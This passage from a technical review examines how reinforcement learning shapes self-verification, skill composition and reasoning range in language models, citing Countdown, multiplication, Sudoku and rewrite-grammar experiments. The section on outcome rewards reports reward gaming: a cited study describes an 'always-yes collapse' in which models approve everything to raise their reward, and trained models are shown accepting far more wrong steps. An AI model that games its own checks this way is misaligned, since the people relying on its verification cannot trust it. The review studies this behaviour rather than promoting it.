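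All four models could detect errors of the first type, though the weakest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, classified only about 60% of the test pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 12% on the second type. The reason appears to be a group of attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the two numbers match. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. If a wrong result is repeated, the digits match and the model accepts the solution. When the researchers replaced the activations of six consistency heads with activations from a problem whose numbers did not match, the model began to detect the repeated errors.

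All four models gave the correct sum every time when asked to complete the equation. But a probe could read that sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Copying the internal vector from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

This is the closest independent support for Lee and colleagues' account, since no one appears to have repeated their ablations on another Countdown model. In both cases, a few heads compare numbers in the text, and the model does not recalculate anything. Comparison is a sensible way to check a Countdown answer because the target in the prompt is always right, but in the word problems both numbers may be wrong.

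Bertolazzi and colleagues also mention that Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single-digit tokens. A target of 28 is therefore two tokens, and a result of 23 matches only the first. A full explanation of the Countdown model would have to show how it combines the digit matches to decide whether the result equals the target.

### The base model and a larger reasoning model

Lee and colleagues found similar components in Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning. They suspect that the training strengthened an existing mechanism. This seems likely, since detecting that a number has occurred before often helps in predicting ordinary text.

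Research on backtracking offers a partial parallel. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. Adding this direction to a reasoning model derived from that base model made the reasoning model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. The later training seems to have given an existing direction a new use, rather than only strengthening an existing behavior.

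Something like checking may arise even in models trained from scratch without reward. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small transformers to imitate arithmetic solutions that contained some errors. At one stage of training, the models' predictions temporarily became less certain. The paper interprets this as implicit self-verification, though uncertainty alone is weak evidence of a check.

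Lee and colleagues then studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate R1's traces. Instead of training a new probe, they used 100,000 random tokens to fit a linear map from the small model's token vectors to the large model's, then translated the original probe's direction with this map. The translated direction led them to output vectors that promote "success", "equal" and "no problem", and to others that promote "not" in Portuguese, German, Indonesian, Norwegian and Dutch. This is good evidence that the two models represent success and failure in similar ways, although the translation was probably easier because they belong to the same family.

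The result for attention heads is much weaker.

| | Countdown model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in total | 576 | 1,920 |
| Minimum share of attention on the target | 10% | 5% |
| Heads that meet it | 33 (6%) | 552 (29%) |
| Heads switched off after narrowing | 3 (0.5%) | 351 (18%) |

Even without these 351 heads, the larger model often corrected itself after rejecting a right answer. The threshold also needed careful adjustment. At 10%, the ablation worked fully in only 0.4% of cases and partially in 25%. At 2.5%, it removed so many heads that the model often stopped writing in the expected format. An ablation that removes nearly a fifth of the heads may well disrupt more than self-verification. The general reasoning model seems to attend to the target, but it uses many more heads to do so and has other ways of recovering when they fail.

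This test still concerns answers that the model can compare with a number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues only speculate that similar components are involved in prior-based verification, where the model has no such target. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models also represent correctness in that case. Probes trained on reasoning models solving mathematics and logic problems predicted with high accuracy whether an intermediate answer was right, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the model when the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by 24% without lowering accuracy. The information is therefore present, but a probe cannot show how the model computes it.

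### Tiny transformers that judge their own steps

Lee and colleagues analysed their model only after training, so they could not tell whether the reward had made its checks more accurate. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, using models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku.

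Their models do multiplication by removing one digit at a time from a factor and adding the partial product to a running total:

12 × 34 + 0 → 12 × 30 + 48 → 12 × 0 + 408

After each step, the model writes a verdict. The binary version gives the whole step a single label, while the detailed version labels each elementary calculation, or each cell of a Sudoku grid. If any label is negative, the model discards the step and tries again from the same state. The models learned to check before reinforcement learning began, by imitating a program's labels of sample steps as right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows how an outcome reward affects checking that a model has already learned.

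A check can make two kinds of error. Let e₋ be the probability that it rejects a correct step and e₊ the probability that it accepts a wrong one, and let μ be the probability that the model proposes a correct step. If the model can retry as often as it likes, the share of accepted steps that are correct is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

The share of correct steps after checking is at least μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that checking improves accuracy whenever the check is better than random guessing. If 80% of steps are correct without checking (μ = 0.8), and the check rejects 10% of correct steps (e₋ = 0.1) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (e₊ = 0.3), the share of correct steps rises to 92%. The chance of getting ten steps right in a row rises from 11% to 45%.

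Retries take time, however. The expected number of attempts for a solution of n steps is n divided by the probability that the check accepts a proposed step. In the example, that is 10/0.78, or about 13, and it rises to 10/0.54, or about 19, if e₋ rises to 0.4. Accepting more wrong steps reduces the number of attempts. When attempts are limited, a check that is too strict can therefore do more harm than one that is too lenient.

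Learning to check sometimes helped a model even when it did not use the check. With checking switched off, the smallest model solved 2% of multiplications with six to eight digits before it learned the binary labels and 53% afterwards. Extra practice doesn't explain the gain, because the same model still solved only 2% after learning the detailed labels with the same worked examples. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to judge steps improves the model's internal representations. The largest model did not benefit from the binary labels in this way.

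Using the check during the test helped most models. It raised the largest model's score on the same multiplications from 65% to 77%, but lowered the smallest model's from 53% to 45% because that model rejected 38% of its correct steps. In Sudoku, letting the model backtrack to an earlier state after four rejected attempts also helped. The 4-million-parameter model with detailed labels solved 5% of the harder puzzles without checking, 17% with retries and 46% when it could also backtrack. Backtracking brought no such gain in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku grid often contains a visible contradiction, but a wrong running total can't be recognized from the number alone.

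### Reinforcement learning made the check more lenient

Yu and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The 4-million-parameter model with binary labels changed as follows on multiplications with six to eight digits.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without checking | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy with checking and retries | 62.2% | 77.0% |
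| Proposed steps that are correct | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Correct steps rejected (e₋) | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong steps accepted (e₊) | 2.4% | 55.5% |

After GRPO, the model was better at multiplication but much worse at detecting its own errors. The share of proposed steps that were wrong fell from 22.4% to 10.1%, but the share of those wrong steps that passed the check rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. As a result, wrong steps that passed the check grew from about 0.5% to about 5.6% of all proposed steps. That wouldn't have happened if the model had only stopped making the errors that were easy to detect. The model must have become more lenient, unless it had started to make errors of a new kind.

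Leniency helps because the number of attempts is limited. Before GRPO, about 18% of the model's proposals were correct steps that it then rejected, and each one used up an attempt. After GRPO, fewer than 2% were. Yu and colleagues add that the model can easily learn to approve steps more readily in general, since this takes only a small change in the last layer, whereas detecting errors better would require better arithmetic.

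The pattern was common across their models. In 20 of the 25 cases where rejection of correct steps fell by more than five percentage points, acceptance of errors rose. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so individual figures may be partly due to chance. The gains barely extended to longer numbers. On multiplications with nine or ten digits, the model in the table improved only from 1.8% to 2.7%.

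In another experiment, the model could choose whether to check each step. Yu and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with those of a program whose error rates they controlled. The program always accepted 10% of wrong steps. When it rejected 10% of correct steps, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps after 25 rounds of GRPO. When it rejected 40%, the model stopped checking entirely. The two error rates then add up to only 0.5, so checking would still have improved accuracy with unlimited attempts, but the model stopped because checking used up too many of its limited attempts.

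An outcome reward can therefore make a model check more or less often without making its checks any better. So we can't tell how many errors R1-Zero catches from the growing number of "wait"s in its traces alone.

Later experiments with larger models show related effects. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in models whose own verdicts determine their reward. Approving everything directly raises their reward, so the incentive to do so is stronger than in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where a program judges the final answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared training on solving problems with training only on judging solutions. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve problems lowered its score for judging solutions from 59.8 to 55.2, while training it only to judge raised that score to 65.7. Across the models tested, training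 only on judging improved problem-solving about as much as training on solving did, and produced shorter traces.

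## Which combinations of skills are learned first in Countdown

Checking can only confirm an answer the model has already proposed, so a Countdown model must also be able to build the right expression. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora examine which expressions small pretrained models learn to build, and in what order. They treat each of the four arithmetic operations as an atomic skill, and define skill composition as combining several operations into one expression.

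A trained model can generalise beyond its training puzzles in two ways. Length generalisation means solving puzzles with more numbers than those in training. A model that can add up four numbers may manage five by repeating the procedure once more. Compositional generalisation means combining familiar operations in a new structure, without any increase in puzzle size. For example, a model may have practised division and addition on three-number puzzles but never added a number to a quotient. If it can still find 9 / 3 + 1 = 4, it has generalised compositionally. Scores on larger puzzles do not separate the two abilities, because a larger puzzle may need both more operations and a new arrangement of them.

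### From an expression to a pattern

To recognise a new arrangement, Park, Kaur and Arora need a rule for when two expressions count as the same. They turn each expression into a tree and then into a standard form, which they call its pattern. The steps for 8 + (2 × 9) / 3 are as follows.

1. The last operation, the addition, becomes the root of the tree. The number 8 is on its left and (2 × 9) / 3 on its right.
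2. Neighbouring multiplications and divisions merge into one node, which records that 2 and 9 multiply and 3 divides. Neighbouring additions and subtractions would merge in the same way.
3. Where the order makes no difference, the part with more numbers goes first, so the product moves in front of the 8.
4. Letters replace the numbers from left to right, which gives A × B / C + D.

The expression 9 / 3 × 2 + 8 has the same pattern. With four numbers, the 320 combinations of brackets and operations reduce to 96 patterns. There are 558 patterns for five numbers and 3,494 for six.

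The shape of a pattern depends on how many numbers are on each side of the root. A × B / C + D has three on the left and one on the right, so it is left-heavy. A × B + C × D is balanced. The solution 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) = 24 has the right-heavy pattern A / (B − C / D). Right-heavy patterns exist only with subtraction or division at the root, because the sides of a sum or product can be swapped to put the heavier one on the left.

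For each pattern, Park, Kaur and Arora calculate precision, the share of the model's final answers with that pattern that are correct. They call a pattern reliable if its precision is at least 80%. Precision differs from the share of puzzles solved, because a model that answers with A / B − C when it hasn't found a solution lowers that pattern's precision, even if it solves every puzzle that needs the pattern.

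These measures describe the model's outputs. High precision on A / B + C does not show which attention heads or neurons produce the pattern, or whether the same ones produce it inside a larger expression. Park, Kaur and Arora infer from the answers that the model reuses skills, but they report no experiment comparable to the ablations that Lee and colleagues used to study verification.

### More numbers than in training

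Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on three- and four-number puzzles. The dataset was balanced so that the patterns were nearly equally common. A correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct solution earned another 0.9.

The two smaller models often learned to earn the format reward first. They stopped writing a trace and gave an expression straight away. Some runs never got past this stage, while in others the model abruptly began to write traces again and its accuracy rose. Starting with larger groups (16 rollouts for the smallest model and 8 for the next) made this recovery more likely, and the researchers then reduced the group size to four. Their averages cover only successful runs, two for each of the smaller models and three for the largest, so they don't measure how often training succeeds.

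They also left out the division by the standard deviation in the GRPO formula. Suppose one rollout in a group of four earns the format reward of 0.1 and the other three earn nothing. Its advantage is 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 1.73, the same advantage a fully correct answer would get if the other three earned nothing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 60% accuracy with the division and 85% without it.

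The successful runs of that model gave these results.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Pass@32 before training | Pass@32 after training | Average accuracy after training | Puzzles with all 32 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 94% | 83% | 63% |
| 5 (not in training) | 2% | 68% | 36% | 13% |
| 6 (not in training) | 1% | 41% | 10% | 0% |

The paper's tables differ slightly, and one lists pass@32 for six numbers as 36%. Model size made only a modest difference. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 75% on five numbers and scored about the same as the smallest model on six.

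The model failed about a third of the five-number puzzles on all 32 attempts. With a 36% chance of success on every attempt at every puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them at least once, so the results indicate that the remaining failures are not random. By the end of training, the model had produced almost every five-number pattern at least once, but it used far fewer of them reliably.

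### Patterns left out of training

A more direct test of compositional generalisation keeps the size of the puzzles fixed. Park, Kaur and Arora removed the pattern A / B + C from the training data, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it once part of the calculation is done. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model ten test puzzles for each removed pattern and sampled 1,024 answers per puzzle. The table shows how many of the 10,240 answers for each pattern solved the puzzle using that pattern.

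| Missing pattern | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A / B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A / B + C / D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A − B / C − D | 27 | 5,078 |
| A / (B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| (A / B + C) / D | 0 | 21 |

All 15 patterns became more common as correct solutions, and the three-number pattern, A / B + C, appeared before the larger patterns related to it. But the model recovered some patterns much more often than others. On the A / B + C puzzles, more than half of its attempts reached a correct solution with that pattern, compared with only 0.2% on the (A / B + C) / D puzzles. Some of the other attempts may have solved the puzzle with a different pattern.

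This is good evidence that practice with some combinations helps with others. It is less certain that the model had no practice at all with the missing ones. Removing every puzzle built from A / B + C does not remove every puzzle that it can solve. The numbers 4, 2 and 2 make 4 as 4 + 2 − 2, but also as 4 / 2 + 2. If puzzles like this remained in the data, some rollouts could have earned a reward for a supposedly unseen pattern. The base model also wrote A / B + C 1,335 times across the whole test, mostly in wrong answers, so training may have taught it when to use the pattern more than how to form it. (Whether that counts as a new ability is a separate dispute.)

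Practising operations one at a time seems to be much less effective than practising them in sequences. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO to update data structures, for example by inserting a number into a list or deleting one. Training on single operations improved those operations but barely helped with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate over a sequence. Sequences can also lead to situations that rarely occur in single-step practice, where the model makes more errors.

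The choice of training puzzles also affected whether the Countdown model learned anything beyond the format. Park, Kaur and Arora trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times on each of several sets of puzzles. All three runs got past the format-only stage when trained only on four-number puzzles, but none did when trained only on three-number puzzles or on a set without the right-heavy four-number patterns. All three runs also got past it when trained on a random half of all patterns, and the model went on to use more than 95% of the patterns.

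The success with four-number puzzles alone is surprising, since the base model solved practically none of them in testing. Easier puzzles therefore cannot be the only source of its first rewards. But each training step at this stage used 256 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 attempts, so a success rate of one in 10,000, too low to show up in the test, would still produce a right answer every two or three steps. The failure with three-number puzzles is harder to explain, and it contrasts with Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer model, which learned from easy examples alone. Park, Kaur and Arora suggest that the model needs varied attempts that earn a high reward, but they do not test this separately and have only three runs per training set.

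### Balanced patterns come first

Among four-number patterns, the models learned the balanced ones first and most reliably. The next table gives precision after training, separately for division and subtraction at the root. For the largest model, the values are from the checkpoint just before the training reward began to fall.

| Root and shape | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
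| Division, balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

Balanced patterns may have an advantage because they are shallower. In a balanced four-number expression, no number goes through more than two operations, the same maximum as in a three-number puzzle. In the other four-number shapes, some numbers go through three. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of balance from the effect of depth.

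Balanced structures may also lose their advantage as tasks grow. In He and colleagues' experiments, the hardest tasks required the model to work through separate branches and then merge the results. Even after training on complete tasks of this kind, accuracy fell sharply as the inputs grew. These inputs had up to 30 elements, while a balanced Countdown expression has only two short branches to remember. The branching tasks also used a different data structure from the others, so their shape may not be the only reason they were hard.

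Left-heavy and right-heavy patterns are equally deep, so depth cannot explain the difference between them. In the smallest model, the difference was 16 percentage points for division and 8 for subtraction. Park, Kaur and Arora found the same order of learning in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and in Llama-3.2-3B after brief supervised training on the answer format. The order also persisted when they reversed the sorting rule or grouped the expressions exactly as the model wrote them.

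### The lookahead bottleneck

Park, Kaur and Arora's explanation is that a model writing from left to right must commit to a right-heavy expression before it has worked out the difficult part. They call this the lookahead bottleneck. To write 8 / (3 − 8 / 3), the model has to choose the first division before it writes the bracket, although that division helps only because the bracket equals 1/3. In a left-heavy expression such as 2 × 9 / 3 + 8, the longer calculation comes first and the model can choose the last operation afterwards.

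Experiments on a simpler task show that needing to look ahead can slow learning. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on graphs in which several arms meet at a centre. The input gives the connections and a target at the end of one arm, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the target. The first step is hard because choosing the right arm requires tracing it to its end. The number of training examples left-to-right models needed rose steeply with graph size. Diffusion models, which can fill in tokens in any order, started at the target and needed far fewer. When both kinds of model had to write the path backwards, they needed about the same number of examples. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) had earlier called the general problem "subgoal imbalance",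 meaning that some tokens are much harder than others to predict from the preceding text alone.

The left-to-right models eventually learned the task, so lookahead is hard but possible to learn. A Countdown model can also avoid the need for lookahead by first writing 3 − 8 / 3 = 1/3 in its trace, finding that 8 divided by this makes 24, and only then writing the full expression. Park, Kaur and Arora measure only final answers, so their results do not show how often the models do this.

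Their most direct test of the explanation was to change the notation. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model to write functions, so that 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) becomes div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). Every operation now comes before both of its inputs, so left-heavy expressions need as much lookahead as right-heavy ones. As predicted, most of the difference between the two shapes disappeared, while balanced patterns remained easiest. This supports the explanation, but the test would have been stronger with the smallest model. In ordinary notation, the 3-billion-parameter model finished training only one or two percentage points worse on right-heavy patterns than on left-heavy ones, so there was little difference to remove.

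The bottleneck also seems to matter less in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, precision on right-heavy division was three points lower than on left-heavy division, with a standard deviation of 17 points across the three runs. Right-heavy subtraction was slightly ahead of left-heavy, but the subtraction figures are a doubtful test. The paper classes A − B / C − D as right-heavy because it equals A − (B / C + D), but a model can write and calculate it from left to right without the brackets. The large penalty for right-heavy patterns is therefore best established for division in the smallest model.

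### Is the order specific to reinforcement learning?

Park, Kaur and Arora also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate correct solutions that included no trace. Its pass@32 was 82% on four numbers and 33% on five, compared with 94% and 68% after GRPO. Supervised training also worked well on familiar sizes and much less well on larger ones in experiments by He and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that when supervised models get a new combination wrong, they often reuse structures from their training data.

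On four-number puzzles, the supervised model learned the shapes in the opposite order, with right-heavy patterns first and balanced ones last. Park, Kaur and Arora conclude that the original order comes from reinforcement learning and not from the dataset. But the reversal fits poorly with their explanation that right-heavy patterns are hard because they require lookahead. The supervised model also writes from left to right, and it has no trace in which to try out the bracket before choosing the division. If lookahead were the main difficulty, this model should have struggled with right-heavy patterns at least as much as the one trained with reinforcement learning.

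The comparison is inconclusive. It uses one run, and the researchers had to lower the threshold for counting a pattern as reliable from 80% to 50% because the supervised model did not reach 80% on most four-number patterns. On five-number puzzles, the range of patterns the supervised model produced followed the same order as after reinforcement learning.

Right-branching expressions are also harder in a task without any Countdown training. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to turn arithmetic expressions into word problems, from which a second model had to recover the expression. Among expressions of equal depth, accuracy fell as more operations had another operation as their right-hand input, with an average rank correlation of −0.48. The penalty is therefore less likely to be specific to reinforcement learning. But it may have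 a different cause here, since the model is given the complete expression and does not need to plan one. Nested right-hand parts may be awkward to describe in prose.

Park, Kaur and Arora looked for a similar pattern in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They studied Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a theorem-proving model with 32 billion parameters, and selected proofs that begin by splitting the goal in two. A proof is left-heavy if the first part takes at least 60% of the two parts' combined steps, and right-heavy if it takes at most 40%. For example, a proof with three steps in the first part and two in the second is left-heavy.

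In the model's supervised training data, 35% of these proofs were right-heavy. After reinforcement learning, 29% of the model's own proofs of theorems from that data were right-heavy, while the balanced share had risen from 51% to 56%. On other theorems, whose reference proofs were divided about equally among the three shapes, only 13% of the model's proofs were right-heavy.

The shift is in the expected direction, but the supervised model was not available, so the comparison used its training data in place of its outputs. Some of the difference may therefore have existed before reinforcement learning. The counts also do not show that right-heavy proofs fail more often. The opening step commits the prover to much less than a division does in Countdown, because proving that P holds if and only if Q does normally requires showing both directions, whichever is longer.

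## Whether reinforcement learning builds new strategies or strengthens old ones

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, the 1.5-billion-parameter Countdown model regularly used patterns missing from its training data after GRPO. The base model had already written some of these patterns, mostly in wrong answers. Researchers disagree about whether a gain like this is a new ability or an old one made more reliable, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they define "new" differently.

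### What "new" can mean

A strategy might be absent from the base model, present but rare, or assembled from parts that were present.

Strictly speaking, almost nothing is absent. A transformer gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any text by luck, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* In practice, researchers treat a solution as absent if the base model never finds it in some large number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

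1 − (1 − s)^k

A model given 1,024 attempts at a problem has a 64% chance of solving it at least once if it succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, but only a 1% chance if it succeeds once in 100,000. A score of zero at pass@1024 therefore means that success is very rare but may still be possible.

Training assembles a strategy from existing parts if the base model can take each step but almost never takes all of them together. Suppose a solution has five steps and the base model takes each with a probability of 5%. It completes the solution about once in 3.2 million attempts. If training raises the probability of each step to 90%, the model succeeds 59% of the time. Researchers can accurately say that training strengthened what was already there if they look at individual steps, or that the model gained an ability it almost entirely lacked if they look at complete solutions.

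*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test, which compares the base model with the trained model when each gets a large number of attempts, k, at every problem. If the trained model does better on the first attempt but no better at large k, training has mainly made it more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already sample. If it solves problems that the base model fails within the same number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

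### The case that training only sharpens the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for sharpening. For mathematics, it compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts allowed per problem, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Tests with code and images gave similar results. In the paper's own training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

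Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution, and that the base model limits what the trained one can do. They also checked that the base model's successes after many attempts were not lucky guesses. It produced at least one valid reasoning trace for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Their method can also detect a real gain, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts k.

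Their evidence about the reasoning paths is weaker. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and found that the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as the most typical of its own. This test covered only two competition problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a text, so a few unlikely choices barely change it. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in 1,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, although the base model would almost never choose that token.

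*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that the ability was already in the base model, but it also means that a base model's score depends on how researchers prompt it.

An average can also hide gains. If training makes ten problems solvable and eleven others unsolvable, pass@k falls despite the ten gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. Some problems would also change from unsolved to solved if the base model repeated the test without further training. A problem it solves once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of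 no success in 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of at least one in the next 256. More convincing evidence of gains is that training on only the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

### Longer training and composed functions

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a 2025 project involving researchers at NVIDIA. Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise its argument as being that long enough training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The project started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's traces. To keep the model exploring, the developers discarded groups whose rewards were all the same and periodically replaced the reference copy of the model.

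Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested its models with thousands of attempts per question. The second version and its base model compared as follows on 3,404 questions.

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The trained model lost about 7% of the base model's successes and solved about 6% of its failures. Wu and colleagues emphasise that losses outnumber gains by more than three to one, but the base model had about three times as many successes to lose (2,563) as failures to reverse (841). The results also differ by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the trained model solved 96% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On another version of graph colouring, the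 trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue more specifically, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that language models learn "genuinely new skills" by composing old ones. In their task, a skill is the ability to predict what a function does to a string. If f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, then g(f(abc)) is ccba. The model first learned individual functions through ordinary next-token training. Reinforcement learning on single functions then improved only its predictions for single functions, while reinforcement learning on simple compositions taught it to compose. This skill extended to longer compositions than those in training, and to a different task whose individual functions the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

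In a blog post about the experiments, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k result holds only on tasks where the base model already does well with many attempts. If the base model can already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark this way, the trained model has few new problems left to solve.

Other experiments suggest that a model needs some examples of composition before reinforcement learning can improve it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended composition to problems with three to five parts if the model had first imitated two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four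 string functions. After a warm-up on worked compositions, the model started at about 40% and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50%, with half the training tokens.

These results can both be true, because an outcome reward works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Yuan and colleagues began with simple compositions, while *Select and Improve* started with compositions of at least three parts.

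### A grammar in which researchers can check every step

All these studies used models with largely unknown pretraining data, so a composition that seems new may have appeared in that data. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid this problem with their rewrite grammar. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of 5 to 50 single expansions and contractions. Judging by its dimensions, the model has about 38 million parameters.

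They then rewarded the model only if it followed the format and contracted a given string to the right final letter. A program sorts every contraction the model writes into one of four types. The examples below assume a grammar whose only rules contract dff to b, ae to c, and bc to a.

| Type of step | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | dff → b | Applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Merges two successive rules, since ae → c gives bc, and bc → a |
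| Parallel | dffae → bc | Applies two independent rules at once |
| Spurious | dffae → d | Does not follow from the rules |

The pretraining data contained only primitive steps. At difficulty 2 and above, the model needs macro or parallel steps to stay within the 256-token limit. Reinforcement learning used difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests went up to difficulty 5.

Before this training, the model did poorly even with many attempts. The table shows the share of problems it solved at least once, with 16 problems at each difficulty.

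| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. By the usual test, GRPO had extended the range of problems the model could solve. The samples are small (a solve rate of 18.75% is three problems out of 16), but the pattern is consistent across the difficulty levels.

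The token limit makes this result easier to interpret but also less general. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved some of the harder problems one rewrite at a time. Training therefore gave the model a compressed way to do what its existing steps could in principle do.

At first, successful traces consisted mostly of primitive steps, which became more reliable. Macro steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive steps around iteration 12,500. Parallel steps emerged later still. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of its macro steps reused ones it had written at earlier checkpoints, so it did not depend on finding a new shortcut by chance for each problem.

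Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but the gains then levelled off. The model trained this way also wrote many non-primitive steps, most of them spurious, so a lack of exploration does not explain the plateau. With GRPO, spurious steps remained rare while valid shortcuts became more common.

The reward can produce this result without checking whether each step is valid, because a valid shortcut leaves a string that still contracts to the right letter, while a spurious one usually leads to a different letter. This explanation works best if the model is not given the target letter in advance, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it is. In the main text, the model receives only the string, but in an appendix it also receives the target. If the model could see the target, it could always earn the reward by jumping straight to it, and it would be harder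 to explain why GRPO did not train it to do so.

### Why GRPO filters out bad steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by calculating how GRPO treats any feature of a trace, such as a particular spurious step. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group succeed. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n)) / G, so the advantages are

A⁺ = √((G − n) / n) for each success

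A⁻ = −√(n / (G − n)) for each failure

If the feature occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the total push on it is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain it:

A⁺k⁺ + A⁻k⁻ = √(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The square root is positive, so the sign depends only on the expression in brackets. GRPO makes a feature more common if it occurs in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and less common if the reverse is true. (The calculation ignores the limits on update size and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.)

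Take a group of eight rollouts, four of which succeed, and a spurious step that appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The push is

√(4 × 4) × (2/4 − 3/4) = 4 × (−0.25) = −1

GRPO therefore suppresses the step, even though half of the successful rollouts contain it.

Rejection fine-tuning uses only the four successes, two of which contain the spurious step, so imitation pushes the rate of that step towards 50%. This is an increase if the model normally writes the step in 30% of its rollouts for this problem and this group happened to contain unusually many, but a decrease if the normal rate is 62.5%, as in this group.

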